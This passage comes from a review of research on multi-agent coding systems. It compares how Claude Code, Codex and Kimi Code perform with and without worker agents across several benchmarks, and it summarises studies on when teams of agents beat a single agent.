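| Tokens per solved task, millions | 7.7 → 24.1 | 8.4 → 16.0 | 5.8 → 15.5 |

Overall, workers raised Codex's success by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. They lowered Kimi Code's by 5.4 points and Claude Code's by 11.9, and both drops are statistically significant. They multiplied token use by 1.41 in Claude Code, 2.36 in Kimi Code and 3.31 in Codex.

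The losses were largest on SWE-bench Verified, where the fix is often small and leaves little work to divide. Claude Code solved 29 issues only when it worked alone and 5 only when it used workers. It took 28 minutes per issue with workers and 17.5 minutes alone. On LoopsBench, where agents build on their own earlier work, it completed two tasks alone and six with workers. All three products also passed a larger share of LoopsBench's tests with workers, by 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points.

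Li and colleagues found a rough link between task size and the benefit of using workers. They ordered the four long benchmarks by the average size of the reference solution and measured how much workers changed the share of tests passed. Averaged over the three products, the change was −8.3 percentage points on RepoZero, 0 on NL2Repo, +1.2 on ProgramBench and +4.3 on LoopsBench. Claude Code accounted for almost all of the loss on RepoZero, and Codex for almost all of the gain on ProgramBench.

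Most ProgramBench runs show little about the effect of workers because Claude Code and Kimi Code ran out of time with or without them. They used nearly all of the 40 minutes and passed less than 2% of the tests. When Lyu and colleagues let Opus 5.5 work alone until it finished, it passed 90.7% of the tests on its ten tasks. The models and tasks differ, but the time limit probably accounts for much of the gap.

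Runs with workers took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. The exception was Kimi Code on ProgramBench, which reached the limit in both modes. Of the 366 cases where a product solved the same task with and without workers, the run with workers was faster in 102, and at least 20% faster in 46 of those.

Li and colleagues take the tasks solved only when workers were available as a sign that workers extend what an agent can do, but with one run per mode, this is hard to distinguish from luck. Codex solved nine SWE-bench issues only with workers and another nine only without them, and two ordinary runs of the same agent might differ in the same way.

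Li and colleagues looked closely at 131 pairs of runs in which the one with workers did better or finished much sooner, and these show how workers can help. In one pair, eight workers handled packaging files and checks for a text-extraction library while Kimi Code's main agent wrote the core algorithm, and the job took 468 seconds instead of 734. In another, Codex and one of its workers each built a replacement for a game environment. The main agent combined the best parts and passed 292 of 391 tests, while the run without workers produced a program that didn't build. On a set of security exercises, a worker found a mathematical detail that the main agent needed for its attack on a digital signature, in time for it to be used. In all three cases, the main agent had useful work of its own while the workers ran, and then used what they returned.

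### When a single agent is already good

A larger study of agents in general, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It compared a single-agent design with four team designs on six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompts, tools and computing budget were the same across 260 configurations. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

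Whether a team did better than a single agent depended heavily on the type of task. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better. On a game that requires planning a sequence of dependent steps, every team design did 39% to 70% worse. These are relative changes, so an 80.8% improvement would raise a success rate of 30% to about 54%.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much each design amplified errors in the record of a run. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and the system combined their outputs, and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked the work before combining it. These figures can't compare rates of failed tasks, because if a single agent fails a fifth of the time, a team can't fail 17 times as often. The results support checking agents' work before combining it, but they don't show how many more tasks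 would succeed.

Kim and colleagues report what they call a capability ceiling, the finding most relevant to choosing a team. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks, extra agents tended to lower the score, because the losses from coordination outweighed the remaining possible gains. Li and colleagues' results fit this only roughly. On SWE-bench Verified, the three products solved 71% to 83% of tasks alone, and none gained from workers. On LoopsBench, they solved 25% or less alone, and two of the three gained. Claude Code's results on two other benchmarks don't fit the 45% threshold. It solved 42.7% of RepoZero tasks alone and lost 16 points with workers, while on NL2Repo it solved 57.7% alone and gained almost 8.

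The 45% figure is best read as a tendency, because Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance on data it hadn't seen. The model was better at choosing among designs, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. Scores on benchmarks that give partial credit, such as ProgramBench, also can't be read directly as the share of tasks solved, since a single agent can pass 75% of the tests without finishing any of the programs.

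In experiments by Li, Dam and Ahmed, single agents reviewed code about as well as teams of specialists and cost far less, even though reviewers can read the same change at once and, unlike agents that build software, never have to merge code. One of the teams was Hydra Reviewer, whose 18 agents each look for one kind of problem. The researchers merged the 18 sets of instructions into one prompt for a single agent and ran both systems on 328 changes to Java code.

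| Reviewer | Accurate comments | Comments asking for a useful change | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 specialists | 48.6% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One agent, merged instructions | 55.8% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Several agents with tools | 74.9% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with the same tools | 63.6% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

The single agents matched or beat the teams on most measures and used between a tenth and a thirtieth of the tokens, but the team with tools made a larger share of fully accurate comments. Limiting each agent on that team to one specialized tool may have held the team back, since the single agent could use all of them. Models stronger than GPT-4o-mini might also do better as specialists, but they would have to do much better to justify using so many more tokens.

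### Easy tasks or hard ones

The two most detailed ProgramBench studies have conflicting results on which tasks benefit most from teams. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, the gain over a single agent was generally largest on easy tasks. Teams that delegated only implementation were the exception and did worst on easy tasks. Lyu and colleagues found larger gains on hard tasks. They note the contradiction but don't resolve it. Both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol but differed in almost everything else.

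| | *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 200, with three runs each | 30, ten per difficulty level, with one to three runs each |
| Harness | The researchers' own, with a shell and delegation tools | Codex |
| Reasoning setting | Medium | Extra high |
| Most workers allowed | 5 | 20 |
| Single agent's average run | About 2 minutes, $0.24 to $0.38 | 39 minutes, $5.69 |
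| Single agent's average score | 52% to 58% | 76% |

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because their single agents ran for different lengths of time. An agent that stops after two minutes and about 20 tool calls may leave simple features unfinished even in a small program. A few workers can find and fix these cheaply, but in a large program they can cover only a fraction of what is missing. An agent that works for 39 minutes has probably done most of an easy task already, so workers have more left to do on hard tasks. Neither study varied the reasoning setting to test this explanation.

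The two studies also cover different price ranges. The most expensive Sol team in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* cost $2.55 per task, less than half as much as Lyu and colleagues' single agent. The team scored 63%, while the single agent scored 76% on a sample with a larger share of hard tasks. The samples and harnesses differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that one agent working longer at a higher reasoning setting can achieve more than a team of agents that each stop early.

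The limit on workers probably matters less, since raising it from 5 to 20 barely changed scores in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. The instructions may matter more, because most orchestrators in that study were told which stages to delegate, while Lyu and colleagues' main agents decided for themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model that both studies tested on the full range of difficulty, Lyu and colleagues' median gain in the random sample was nearly the same on hard tasks (2.0 points) as on the others (1.7). The stronger evidence for hard tasks comes from their later models and from the Claude Code runs.

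The choice of lead model can change the result as much as task difficulty does. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* also tested other models on 30 tasks, again ten from each difficulty level. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points from its workers at 2.3 times the cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash delegated as readily as the GPT-5.6 models, but Haiku lost 4.0 points and Gemini lost 0.6.
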